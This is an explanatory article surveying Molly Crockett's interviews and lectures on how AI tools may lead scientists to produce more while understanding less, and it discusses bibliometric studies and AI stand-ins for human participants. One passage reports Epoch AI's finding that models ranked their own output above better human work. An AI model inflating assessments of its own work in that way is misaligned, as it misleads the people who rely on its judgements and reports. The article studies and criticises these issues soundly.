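# Molly Crockett's talks and interviews on AI, science and human understanding

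## Crockett, the 2024 Nature paper and the appearances that followed

Molly Crockett, who publishes as M. J. Crockett, is a cognitive scientist at Princeton University. They mainly study moral cognition, or how people tell right from wrong and when they help, punish, forgive or trust one another. In March 2024, Crockett and the Yale anthropologist Lisa Messeri published a paper in Nature arguing that artificial intelligence (AI) tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less. Crockett has since spoken often about AI in science on podcasts, in lectures and in the press, and has extended the argument from research to teaching and emotional support.

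### From online outrage to AI

Crockett studied psychobiology at UCLA and took a doctorate in experimental psychology at Cambridge. They then worked with economists and neuroscientists in Zürich and London and held posts at Oxford and Yale before moving to Princeton, according to the Crockett Lab. Interviewed by Wendy Hasenkamp for the Mind & Life Podcast's *Changing the World is a Group Project* (2025), Crockett recalled choosing neuroscience because it looked like the most prestigious path open to an ambitious student. They added that the same student would probably choose AI today. Crockett grew less satisfied with quantitative methods over the years because some of what we know about people does not fit into a spreadsheet or a brain scan.

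Crockett began working on outrage in 2016. They were living in Britain during the Brexit vote, Donald Trump was elected within months, and they noticed they were spending whole mornings on Facebook. They had studied how habits form and recognised the pattern. Likes arrive unpredictably, and unpredictable rewards build habits best. Expressing outrage at wrongdoing also makes people look trustworthy to others, and the platforms' algorithms favour whatever holds attention. Crockett hypothesised that social media trains its users to express outrage.

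To test this idea, Crockett worked with William Brady, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Killian McLoughlin, then a research technician, to build a machine-learning program that estimated the probability that each of millions of tweets contained outrage. The team's results, published in 2021, pointed to two mechanisms. People matched their tone to that of their network, and the more reward their outrage drew one day, the more likely they were to post more of it the next.

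In another set of studies, the researchers messaged Twitter users who had just posted something outraged and asked how outraged they had felt, on a scale from 1 to 7. They had to ask because a program can label the words of a tweet but can't show what the person who wrote it felt. Other users who read the same tweets consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, most of all if they spent a lot of time reading about politics on social media.

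Messeri, by contrast, is an ethnographer, who does research through long, close involvement with the people she studies, and she has written a book about virtual reality in Los Angeles. She also brought to the collaboration a background in science and technology studies, which examines how social, political and economic forces shape science and technology. As well as asking whether a tool gives correct answers, scholars in that field ask why researchers trust it and which other kinds of work it displaces.

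The two started with a narrow case, a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences claiming that machine learning could predict from a paper's words alone whether its findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Crockett, Messeri and several colleagues sent the journal a critical letter, which Messeri lists in *ai and science* as a forerunner of the Nature paper. In *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process*, a joint interview with Scientific American from June 2024, Crockett said the claim had struck them as technically implausible. Messeri said they finally decided to write because of a bolder proposal to replace human research subjects with large language models (LLMs), programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce text.

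### What the Nature paper examined

In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, Messeri and Crockett (2024) reviewed recent publications in which scientists described what AI could do for research, and sorted the scientists' hopes into categories. They did not test any AI systems. They included publications that used the general phrase "artificial intelligence" or named a method that falls under it, most often machine learning, natural language processing or LLMs.

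They describe this method in a short note, without giving the number of publications or a search procedure. They also say that the list is not exhaustive and that they included only the hopes most relevant to the risks they wanted to discuss. In *Science Is a Human Endeavor*, an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Messeri told Bender and Hanna (2024) that the material came from Science, Nature and other top-tier journals. The paper is therefore good evidence that these ideas had reached the most prestigious journals in science, but poor evidence of how many working scientists held them.

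The hopes were that AI would fill four roles. As Oracle, AI digests the scientific literature and suggests hypotheses. One computer scientist at an AI laboratory foresaw machines doing most of the reading of research. As Surrogate, AI stands in for data or participants. In one case described in Scientific American, computer scientists put ChatGPT through Stanley Milgram's 1960s obedience experiment, in which people believed they were giving a stranger electric shocks. Seventy-five percent of the simulated participants went to 300 volts or beyond.

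As Quant, AI analyses data too large or complex for people to handle. This was already established practice in biology, where researchers used such tools to label protein functions and cell types. As Arbiter, AI judges research by screening manuscripts or forecasting which findings will replicate, as in the study that had first provoked Crockett and Messeri. They capitalise the four names as a reminder that none of these futures is inevitable.

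Each role also creates demand for the others. Surrogates produce datasets so large that only a Quant can analyse them, and the extra papers that result need an Arbiter to judge them and an Oracle to summarise them. A laboratory that adopts one tool to save time may therefore increase the pressure on everyone else to adopt the next.

According to the paper, scientists who trust AI to make up for their own limits can fall into illusions of understanding, believing they understand more about the world than they do. If AI-assisted work then crowds out other methods, questions and viewpoints, science becomes a less inventive, more error-prone monoculture, and the illusions keep scientists from noticing.

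Nature received the manuscript in July 2023, and much about AI has changed since, as Messeri and Crockett expected. They argue that the risks come from how scientists extend trust and choose questions, so a more accurate model would not remove them and a more convincing one might make them worse. On Bender and Hanna's podcast, Messeri granted for the sake of argument that the errors would disappear and autonomous AI scientists would arrive, then asked what science would be like. The argument therefore does not become outdated as models improve, but a better model cannot refute it either, so any test has to look at how scientists behave once they have the tools.

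### The public record since March 2024

The paper drew attention immediately. Nature published an editorial alongside it, calling it a "timely and disturbing warning". Yale put out a release, *Doing more but learning less* (2024), with separate quotations from Crockett and Messeri. Ars Technica's *Producing more but understanding less* opened with a recent peer-reviewed article that contained absurd AI-generated figures, including one of a grotesque rat. This was a slightly odd example for a paper about mistakes that nobody sees, since the rat was obviously wrong.

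Crockett gave few press interviews after that, the most substantial of them to Scientific American, and has said far more on podcasts. On Many Minds (2025), Crockett and Kensy Cooperrider went through the paper's framework role by role, then discussed AI therapists and tutors, the ideology of Silicon Valley and what the episode notes call Crockett's "mid-career crisis".

The lecture closest to the paper is one at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP). Its announcement is undated, but the abstract repeats the paper's almost line by line, which suggests it was given around 2024. The latest lecture is a talk at a symposium of the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Health Incentives and Behavioral Economics. Ross (2026) reported on it in November in *How did we come to expect so much from AI machines*. The title is the start of a question Crockett asked the audience,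 which ends "and so little from ourselves and each other?"

| Date | Occasion | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably about 2024 | Talk at Princeton CITP | The argument of the Nature paper | An abstract; Princeton made no recording |
| 15 April 2024 | Podcast with Bender and Hanna, jointly with Messeri | "AI scientists", self-driving laboratories, hype | Audio and full transcript |
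| June 2024 | Interview in Scientific American, jointly with Messeri | Why they wrote the paper; remedies | Edited transcript |
| 16 January 2025 (conversation in September 2024) | Mind & Life Podcast | Outrage, stories about human nature, chatbots as teachers | Audio and full transcript |
| 26 June 2025 | Many Minds | The four roles, LLMs as experimental subjects, science and technology studies | Audio; the episode page offers a transcript |
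| 1 June 2026 | Two Psychologists Four Beers (podcast) | The label "AI skeptic", empathic AI | Audio |
| Report of 19 November 2026 | Symposium talk, University of Pennsylvania | What people expect of machines and of each other | Written report by Ross |

AI is a minor topic in some other talks. In an undated lecture at the University of Wisconsin, *Imagining worlds anew*, Crockett starts from the biologist E. O. Wilson's remark that humanity has Paleolithic emotions and godlike technology, and questions the fixed idea of human nature behind it. A conversation for the campaign group Third Act dealt mostly with activism and moral psychology. Crockett's writing on AI in this period includes a 2026 essay in the journal Daedalus and the *Crockett Lab Statement on AI and Scientific Research* (August 2026).

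### How far "AI skeptic" fits

Crockett has a reputation among psychologists as an "AI skeptic", and some of Crockett's remarks support it. When Scientific American asked whether it would be an overstatement to say that AI, at worst, poses an existential threat to the human production of scientific knowledge, Crockett did not think so. According to the biography in Dartmouth's *Molly Crockett*, the lab currently studies how technologies "marketed as 'artificial intelligence'" reinforce existing inequalities. The quotation marks around "artificial intelligence" convey some of that skepticism.

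The same biography lists machine learning among the lab's methods. Crockett told Scientific American that they had used it for several years and that advances in AI let scientists ask questions they could not ask before. Crockett grew uneasy while doing this work and watching colleagues' excitement.

In the Nature paper, Messeri and Crockett discuss Quants that estimate things no one can observe directly, such as emotional expression. They write that building such a tool involves dozens or even hundreds of judgement calls, which other teams no longer see when they use the finished product. Crockett's own lab had built such a tool for its outrage research, and that work shows why a user might worry about these hidden choices.

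Crockett's plainest endorsement of some AI tools came on Bender and Hanna's show, which exists to deflate claims about AI. Bender had already objected on air to the phrase "AI tools", preferring "automated pattern matching". Crockett still said that some tools under the AI umbrella are "obviously" useful for science. They said they were troubled by narratives about AI, driven in many ways by industry, that push scientists to adopt the tools before anyone has had time to work out where those tools help and where they mislead.

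Crockett is more reluctant to grant that these successes will extend widely. They agreed with a commentary by Jennifer Listgarten that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, is an extremely rare case that depended on an unusually suitable dataset. Most problems in science, Crockett said, are not going to be like that. Crockett made this forecast in April 2024, and progress in AI could overturn it more easily than the rest of their position, though their complaint about narratives would still stand.

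When Scientific American asked which research AI tools cannot address, Crockett named qualitative work and "any research about human thought and behavior", which is hard to reconcile with their other statements. Taken literally, that would exclude their own outrage studies. But Crockett began the answer by saying that AI cannot yet think like a human, so they probably meant that AI cannot replace the people being studied. This is a much narrower claim, and it is the one the Nature paper defends.

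In the same interview, Crockett said that one can be skeptical about AI in science without being "a hater" of it, and that they were excited about its potential. On the Mind & Life Podcast, they said that technology enthusiasts like to call themselves optimists and their questioners pessimists, but "I think it's the other way around". Crockett thinks the people who question replacing humans with machines are the ones with high hopes for humans.

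Messeri and Crockett state in the paper that they do not oppose all use of AI in research. They name uses where the risk may be low, such as composing emails or writing code that the researcher could have written without AI, given enough time. But they add that a scientist who uses the tools competently enough to avoid being fooled may still, by working faster than everyone else, help fill the field with the kind of research that AI makes easy.

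## What understanding requires in science, and how more output can bring less of it

A scientist can have the right answer without understanding it. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Machine understanding* with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object will fall in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of past observations and gets 83 percent of the test questions right. EQUATION uses the formula d = ½gt², where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. It gets only 76 percent right because the formula ignores air resistance.

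LOOK-UP is the better choice for anyone who just needs the numbers. But the philosopher James Woodward ties understanding to the ability to answer "What if things had been different?" questions, and EQUATION is much better for those because the table covers only cases that someone has measured. EQUATION shows that an object falling for twice as long falls four times as far, and anyone who knows the Moon's gravity can use it to work out the answer for the Moon.

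Chen and colleagues leave open which program understands falling objects better, because the answer depends on what understanding means. Some scholars judge it by whether a system has the right internal structure, such as a representation of how distance depends on time, while others judge it by what the system can do. The two views may differ less than they seem to, since EQUATION would also perform better on a test that included the Moon.

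Messeri and Crockett write about what scientists understand and leave open whether AI could understand anything. Even if a program had something like EQUATION inside it, a scientist who saw only its predictions could not explain them. Messeri and Crockett treat explanation as the basis of scientific understanding. They warn against the "prediction–explanation fallacy", in which scientists use a model built for prediction as an explanation, although the most accurate model may bear little relation to the process that produced the data.

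Some scientists would put prediction ahead of explanation. Messeri and Crockett cite a 2017 paper in which Yarkoni and Westfall argued that psychologists should do so. That view deserves to be taken seriously because an explanation that predicts nothing may be only a plausible story, but a good prediction does not necessarily supply an explanation.

### Three illusions in one literature review

Suppose a psychologist wants to know why people forgive friends who have betrayed them, asks an LLM to review the research, and gets a review in which every sentence is true. The psychologist might read that people forgive more readily when they value the friendship and do not expect the friend to hurt them again.

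The psychologist finds this clear and can repeat it to colleagues. Then a colleague asks how people judge whether a friend will hurt them again, or what happens when they can't leave the relationship, and the psychologist has no answer. This is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people overestimate how well they could explain how something works.

Next, the psychologist asks the LLM which questions remain open. It suggests larger samples, new written scenarios and an analysis of a million online apologies, all of which suit questionnaires or text-processing software. A psychologist who takes the list as complete has fallen for the illusion of exploratory breadth, mistaking the questions AI tools can address for all the questions one could ask. The list leaves out spending a year with families in which someone has done something hard to forgive, and the psychologist doesn't think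 of it.

The psychologist may also trust this review more than a colleague's, because an LLM has no career to advance and no favourite theory. Messeri and Crockett call the belief that AI has no standpoint the illusion of objectivity. AI reflects its makers and its training data. If most published studies treat forgiveness as one person's private decision, the review probably will too, and it will tell the psychologist little about communities where families or religious leaders decide. Messeri and Crockett also describe another version of this illusion, in which scientists, mainly those who use AI in place of human participants, believe that AI can represent every standpoint.

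All of these mistakes can happen even when the LLM makes no errors. On Bender and Hanna's podcast in April 2024, Bender described a researcher who had used ChatGPT to look up formulas and turn them into code. In places, ChatGPT had multiplied where it should have divided. Crockett called this "absolutely terrifying", but said that science would still face risks "even if engineers solve the problems of errors and hallucinations". (Hallucinations are falsehoods that a model presents as fact.) Fewer errors might make the illusions harder to dispel, since an obvious error gives the psychologist a reason to open the original papers.

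### From borrowed knowledge to monoculture

"Knowing is a group project", Crockett said on the Mind & Life Podcast, adding that people can overcome their individual limits by working together. Crockett does not blame scientists for relying on what other people know. The problem is that people lose track of where their own knowledge ends.

Messeri and Crockett cite experiments that support this premise. In a 2016 study by Sloman and Rabb, online participants who learned that scientists understood a phenomenon well reported understanding it better themselves, although they had no basis for this. Other researchers found that people overestimate what they know after searching the internet for explanations, and that students do the same after answering test questions with AI assistance.

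The participants in these experiments were not scientists working on their own subjects, and Messeri and Crockett list as an open question whether expertise protects against the illusions. It may well do so, but scientists often turn to AI for help with subjects outside their specialty, where they are more like Sloman and Rabb's participants.

A careful scientist can also keep questioning an LLM, as they would a colleague, until they have an explanation they can use. Messeri and Crockett give reasons to think many will stop earlier. People trust AI more when they have a heavy workload and when a task gets harder. They also like explanations that are simple, broad and full of numbers, which can make them feel they understand something when they do not.

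Researchers also drift towards questions that suit their methods. When social psychologists moved many of their studies online, they came to rely more on self-reports and less on observing behaviour, because it is easier to ask people about their generosity online than to observe it. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists who use AI to favour questions they can turn into numbers. They call the result a "monoculture of knowing", after the practice of growing a single crop, which is efficient but vulnerable to pests.

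A "monoculture of knowers" is a narrowing of the people and viewpoints in science. When most scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared assumptions for a neutral view. Messeri and Crockett cite Emily Martin's 1991 study of how biologists had described the egg and the sperm using stereotypes about women and men, which sometimes delayed better descriptions. Scholars recognised the general problem only after science had become more diverse. Laboratories that replace some staff with a few widely used AI models may all adopt the same assumptions and lose the colleagues most likely to notice them.

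In another study they cite, 73 research teams analysed the same data on immigration and public support for social policies and came to different conclusions. The disagreement is awkward for social science, but it lets readers see how much the answer depends on the analysts' choices. If all 73 teams had given the data to the same AI model, they might have agreed, and readers might have mistaken their agreement for certainty.

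A 2021 mathematical model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, which Messeri and Crockett also cite, comes closest to formally supporting Crockett's point about errors. In the model, companies that all rely on the same algorithm can make worse decisions overall, even if the algorithm is accurate for each company. When the algorithm overlooks a good option, every company misses it. However, the model is about companies, and scientists do not make decisions in quite the same way.

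Crockett told Bender and Hanna that the paper's tagline was "producing more while understanding less". The reasoning is that scientists busy with a stream of new findings will not notice which questions their field has dropped. This could reduce understanding, but not necessarily. If AI lets some scientists answer easy questions faster while everyone else carries on as before, understanding still grows, though unevenly. It falls only if AI-assisted work displaces other work by taking its money, jobs or attention. Crockett expects this to happen, especially in the social sciences.

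The tagline is also unclear about whether scientists would understand less than they do now or less than they could have with a better mix of methods. The second claim is more plausible but much harder to measure.

### Does more output narrow science?

Crockett also told Bender and Hanna about research suggesting that scientists who face a flood of papers tend to cite the canon and become less innovative. Crockett did not name a study, but the description fits Chu and Evans's *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), which the Nature paper cites for a similar claim. Chu and Evans reasoned that overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by relating it to well-known work, and that when new ideas arrive too quickly, they keep one another from getting attention.

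Chu and Evans tested this in 10 large fields, using papers published from 1960 to 2014. These papers, about 90.6 million in total, had more than 1.8 billion citations, according to Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021). Citations were very unequal, and new papers in large fields were unlikely to disrupt existing work. The data end years before ChatGPT, so they concern the volume of research, not AI. In the paper's supplementary information, Chu and Evans acknowledge that they cannot rule out another explanation, that fields grow and settle on a canon as they get older.

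Evans later worked on a study of AI in science, Hao and colleagues' *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026). It examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, chemistry, geology, materials science, medicine and physics. The team used a language model to identify almost 310,000 papers that had relied on AI, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

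Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers, received 4.85 times as many citations and became research leaders 1.4 years earlier, according to the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities*. In a random sample of 10,000 papers, half of which had used AI, the AI papers covered a 4.63 percent smaller range of topics, and this was true in all six disciplines. Scientists also engaged with one another 22 percent less. Hao and colleagues call the result "lonely crowds", popular topics on which many people work without building much on one another's papers.

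These results fit Messeri and Crockett's account well, but they do not establish that AI was the cause. The political scientist Henry Farrell, who has written with Evans, described the career findings as "associational rather than causal" in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science*. An ambitious scientist in a rich laboratory may be more likely both to adopt AI and to publish a lot. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) reports that the team compared AI users with similar researchers, which helps, but a publication database does not measure ambition.

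The same doubt applies to the choice of topics. Evans told Brown that AI excels at finding patterns in large datasets, so its users gather in fields that already have such datasets. Some of those scientists were probably working in those fields before they took up AI.

A bigger problem is that the 4.63 percent comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, so it doesn't measure how far science as a whole has shrunk. The AI papers were less than 1 percent of the total, and adding a narrow set of papers to a broad literature doesn't make the literature narrower unless the new papers replace others. The comparison supports the claim that scientists who use AI cluster around certain questions. Crockett's argument also depends on scientists having stopped asking other questions, and the comparison doesn't show whether any did.

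In the comments on Programmable Mutter, a reader who works at Google DeepMind questioned the measurement. The team used the text of papers to judge how similar they were, so papers that share terms such as "neural network" may look alike even when their subjects differ. The reader also mentioned a study, funded by Google DeepMind, in which AlphaFold helped researchers work out protein structures in less-studied areas. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the objection about vocabulary is still reasonable.

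Other studies of the literature have had differing results. In *When AI Meets Science*, Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas (2026) used an LLM to classify the methods described in 227 million works, and checked its classifications against human coding of 911 abstracts. They too found that AI-supported research was concentrated in a few topics. They also thought it was cited more than it deserved, and found that journals retracted it more often in most fields.

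By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for creativity. It analysed more than a million publications and counted a paper as creative if it was both novel and highly cited. If AI papers attract citations partly because AI is fashionable, as Castro-Torres and colleagues suspect, this measure overstates their creativity.

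Even so, Ding and colleagues could be right about individual papers while Hao and colleagues are right about the whole set. A geologist who applies a neural network to rock samples combines ideas in an unusual way. If a thousand geologists do it, each paper may still look novel compared with the older literature, but together the papers cover a narrow range of topics. Ding and colleagues found that papers applying existing AI models did best at combining known ideas and less well at introducing new terms, roughly as one would expect if scientists were using AI to rearrange existing ideas.

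All three studies cover AI broadly, including methods much older than chatbots. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) is more relevant to LLMs and draws on 38.9 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of papers reporting only statistically significant results had been falling, then rose sharply after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This timing is better evidence of causation than a comparison between users and non-users, although much else changed in medicine after the pandemic.

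This matters for understanding because researchers learn from negative results which ideas have failed. The same study found that LLMs first widened the range of knowledge in medicine and later narrowed it, so a test in the first year or two could have given the opposite result.

Messeri and Crockett expect the risks to outlast today's AI models, but there is also a theoretical case against this. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises two models by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things that scientists already know. Weak or moderately capable AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists do more incremental research. Once AI is capable enough, they turn to more novel work. On this view, the narrowing that Hao and colleagues measured could end as AI improves. Gans's models can't settle the matter, but they give capability a larger role than Messeri and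 Crockett do.

### A test from mathematics

By autumn 2026, AI could solve major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and computers could check the proofs. These proofs are a useful test of an argument Messeri and Crockett made more than two years earlier, because the checking removes almost all worry about errors.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results in computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with the size of the problem. An AI model at Anthropic separately found a faster method, and the company published it in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote in *The Exponential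 Time Refutation* (October 2026) that OpenAI's result came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

A proof in Lean establishes that a theorem is true, but it may not show a reader which steps contain the main ideas or whether the same ideas would solve a different problem. Crockett's distinction between having a reliable answer and understanding it therefore applies even to machine-checked proofs.

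This case shows little sign of the illusions, though. People looked for simpler proofs, which they would have had little reason to do if they believed they already understood the result. Those proofs probably helped others understand it too, since simplifying a proof means finding which parts are unnecessary. Output and understanding seem to have risen together. AI also exposed a blind spot by overturning an assumption that many results had relied on.

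Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had published a declaration on September 11, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but wrote that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. In their view, AI companies harm mathematics by pushing to solve famous problems as a benchmark. Solving problems used to be a good proxy because a person generally had to understand a great deal to prove a hard theorem, but a mathematician can now use AI to get the proof without that understanding.

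This is very close to Crockett's position, and it suggests that some of the field's most prominent people share the concern. It also counts against the idea that scientists will fail to notice the problem, because mathematicians who say that answers are not enough are unlikely to be overrating their own understanding.

Other fields may not cope as well. Experts started work on the proof at once because the Exponential Time Hypothesis was famous, but a minor result may never get that attention. Mathematicians also have an unusually clear idea of what it means to follow an argument from beginning to end. The psychologist with the review of forgiveness has no equivalent of Lean, and probably no colleagues who will spend the week working out which parts of the review matter.

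## What human researchers and human participants contribute

The researchers who simplified OpenAI's proof helped one another understand it, which fits Crockett's view of knowing as a group project. On the Mind & Life Podcast, Crockett said that even young children keep track of who knows what, so they can ask one person about food and another about school. Crockett fears that people who stand to make a lot of money from AI want to replace this shared work with a machine that supposedly knows everything.

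Crockett's case depends on what people know but do not write down, because an LLM learns from the writing of millions of people and could itself be called a group project. Crockett said that people also know things through their bodies, their past experiences and their relationships.

Crockett thinks science loses by cutting itself off from other ways of knowing. Crockett has practised and taught meditation for years, but long kept it apart from their research because scientists tend to look down on anything spiritual. That changed when the Mind & Life Institute invited them to present their research to the Dalai Lama, and meditation teachers commented on drafts of the talk. Crockett now objects to ranking mathematics above physics and chemistry, all of science above the humanities, and university knowledge above Indigenous knowledge and life experience.

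Crockett calls this an epistemic injustice, a philosophical term for harming people as knowers. A credibility excess means believing someone more than their words deserve, perhaps because the speaker is a man or a physicist. A credibility deficit means taking the same words less seriously because the speaker is a woman, is Black or works outside a university. This also harms the community, which understands the world less well when it ignores some of its members. But physicists have earned some of their credibility by making predictions that came true, and Crockett did not explain how to tell earned credibility from excess.

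### The Dalai Lama and his chatbots

Crockett once searched OpenAI's store of custom chatbots for the Dalai Lama and found at least a dozen, including a hybrid of the Dalai Lama and Jesus. They asked one the question they had put to the Dalai Lama in person, about the role of outrage in social justice movements. The chatbot replied that anger alone is not enough and that people need compassion both for those who suffer and for those who cause the suffering, an answer Crockett found entirely reasonable.

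Crockett then watched the video of the real conversation, expecting a much wiser answer. As Crockett recalls it, the Dalai Lama had said that a teacher should respond to a student's misbehavior with love, not anger. The video did not match Crockett's memory at all. In the room, they had felt the answer through their whole body and understood how outrage and compassion fit together, in a way they still struggle to put into words. Crockett concluded that words alone cannot pass on a teaching, and that chatbots cannot teach in this way because they have no mortal, vulnerable human body.

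The story is weak evidence. Crockett was meeting one of the most revered people in the world and had good reason to expect wisdom, so some of the effect could be a credibility excess by Crockett's own definition. Feeling sure that one understands something one can't explain is also close to what the Nature paper warns about. Crockett could reply that some knowledge shows in what people do, as with riding a bicycle. In that case, the test is whether the meeting changed how Crockett deals with outrage, which the story doesn't cover.

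Crockett also cited the psychologist Juliana Schroeder, who has found that people lose empathy and understanding as they move from meeting in person to channels that carry less information, such as text. This is a good argument for meeting in person, but we can't infer from it whether a text message from a human is better than one from a chatbot.

Crockett has the same worry about schools, and mentioned a British classroom in which an AI program had replaced the teachers. Crockett compared the excitement about AI in classrooms with One Laptop per Child, whose founders expected children around the world to teach themselves programming if given laptops. The founders had taught themselves as children, but according to Morgan Ames's book *The Charisma Machine*, which Crockett recommended, they overlooked how much support they had received from the people around them. An AI tutor can explain things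 and answer questions, so it may well do better than a laptop did, but a child who has lost interest may still need an adult to notice.

### What experts know how to do

A biologist using a pipette can hear it draw up a bubble, but when a robot does the pipetting, someone has to spot the bubble on a pressure graph. Nicole Nelson, who studies automated laboratories at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, gave this example at Data & Society's March 2026 panel *The Craft of Science with AI*. She pointed out that people who have never pipetted can read the graph. This opens the work to more people, but it also means that a skilled experimenter may end up watching a machine. Laboratories have a good reason to accept this, because people carry out the same procedure differently and often can't say how, which makes results harder to repeat.

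Messeri, who was on the same panel, complained about how AI companies talk about skill. She had heard a co-founder of Anthropic say in an interview that the company now looks for programmers with the best "taste", which he seemed to use in place of "experience". Messeri found this offensive because it makes expertise gained through years of study and laboratory work sound like a gut feeling. An ethnographer may also decide by intuition which remark to follow up, but that intuition comes from training.

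A team at Stanford had an AI interview about a thousand people for two hours each, and the AI produced roughly half the words. Messeri said an anthropologist would talk much less, so that people could tell their own stories. She also objected to Anthropic's description of 81,000 AI-led interviews as the largest qualitative study ever, and called the study a quantitative analysis of a large amount of language.

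Messeri admitted that she had only scrolled quickly through Anthropic's results. The 81,000 interviews could reveal rare experiences that no ethnographer would come across, and word counts can't show what the Stanford interviews missed. Still, an interviewer who talks half the time should worry anyone who wants to know what people would bring up unprompted.

Kristin Branson, who develops machine-learning tools for neuroscience, was more open to AI. She gladly leaves programming syntax to coding bots, though she thinks computer science training still matters for structuring a program well. She asked for someone to spell out what a programmer with 40 years of experience knows that a bot does not, so that researchers could test for it.

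The research group Epoch AI ran a similar test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). It gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks.

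On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and were poor at picking out the key findings. This supports Messeri's view that expertise involves more than carrying out a procedure. The models also ranked their own output above better human work, which is a bad sign for using AI as an Arbiter. Still, "taste" is a reasonable word for the ability to see which finding matters, so Messeri and the Anthropic co-founder may disagree more about terminology than about what researchers need.

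The test covered only one organisation's work, most of which people can do at a desk. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, and 82 percent is close enough that a newer model might soon meet Epoch's standard. Ethnography will probably take longer because it depends on people's trust.

### AI in place of human participants

Crockett and Messeri return to the Surrogate role in *AI Surrogates and illusions of generalizability in cognitive science* (2025). Supporters hope that surrogates will make it practical to study more kinds of people in more situations. Crockett and Messeri warn that researchers may come to believe their findings apply more widely than they do.

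Studies of real people already generalise from narrow samples. Most participants in cognitive science are WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), yet researchers write about "human" behaviour. Crockett admitted on the Mind & Life Podcast to doing this too. Leading journals expect such general claims, so a young scientist who wrote a whole paper about "Princeton undergraduates" would be at a disadvantage.

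The tasks are narrow as well. Crockett and Messeri call them DEAD, which stands for decontextualized, engineered, anonymized and disembodied. In the dictator game, for example, which psychologists use to measure generosity, a participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger. The participant can't see the stranger's face, knows nothing about what the stranger needs, has no history with them and will probably never meet them.

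At the Data & Society panel, Messeri described how psychologists arrived at such tasks. They first controlled participants' bodies with devices such as chin rests, then sat people at computers to point and click, and later recruited them through online platforms. By the time LLMs appeared, the typical participant was already someone who typed and clicked. When an LLM gives the same answers as people, that partly reflects how much the experiment left out. On the Mind & Life Podcast, Crockett warned that calling such a model "human-like" narrows our idea of what humans are.

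If an LLM plays the dictator game just as American participants do online, that match gives little support to its predictions about how people share food in a Kenyan village or how siblings divide an inheritance. A researcher could check those predictions by studying real villagers or siblings, but would then have the human data that the LLM was supposed to replace.

This problem doesn't rule out using models, since scientists apply them to new cases all the time, but they need a reason to think the new case resembles the old ones. Branson said that all machine learning relies on this kind of assumption, and that in science she doesn't know how to define a problem "like my own problem".

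The best evidence for surrogates is probably Centaur, a model that Binz and colleagues (2025) presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*. They fine-tuned an existing LLM on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's story or structure, or moved to a new domain.

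Centaur must therefore have learned more than a list of answers, which makes it harder to dismiss surrogates as copies of old data. But all its training data came from psychology experiments that the team had put into words, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards WEIRD participants. Centaur generalises well across the kinds of experiments psychologists already run, while Crockett and Messeri are asking about everything else people do.

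Imitating particular individuals is harder. The Stanford team turned each of its interviews into an AI agent (Park et al., *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, 2024). The agents predicted the interviewees' answers to a long-running American survey 85 percent as accurately as the interviewees reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

Peng and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement*. In 19 studies, they compared Americans with AI "twins" given extensive data about each person. The correlation between a person's answers and the twin's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins were better at imitating people with more education and higher incomes, much as one would expect from Crockett and Messeri's argument.

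Newer models may raise these numbers. Even now, surrogates could help a researcher find a confusing question or choose which of 20 experiments to run with people. A mistake at that stage wastes some time, but data from the human participants will usually reveal it.

### Thick empathy and the dispute with Michael Inzlicht

Crockett has a similar disagreement about narrow tasks with Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto. It concerns studies in which people rate written replies to short accounts of someone's experiences, some by an LLM and some by other people. Inzlicht and two colleagues ran four such experiments for *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025). Raters preferred the AI's replies even to those of trained crisis-line workers, and even when they knew which replies came from AI.

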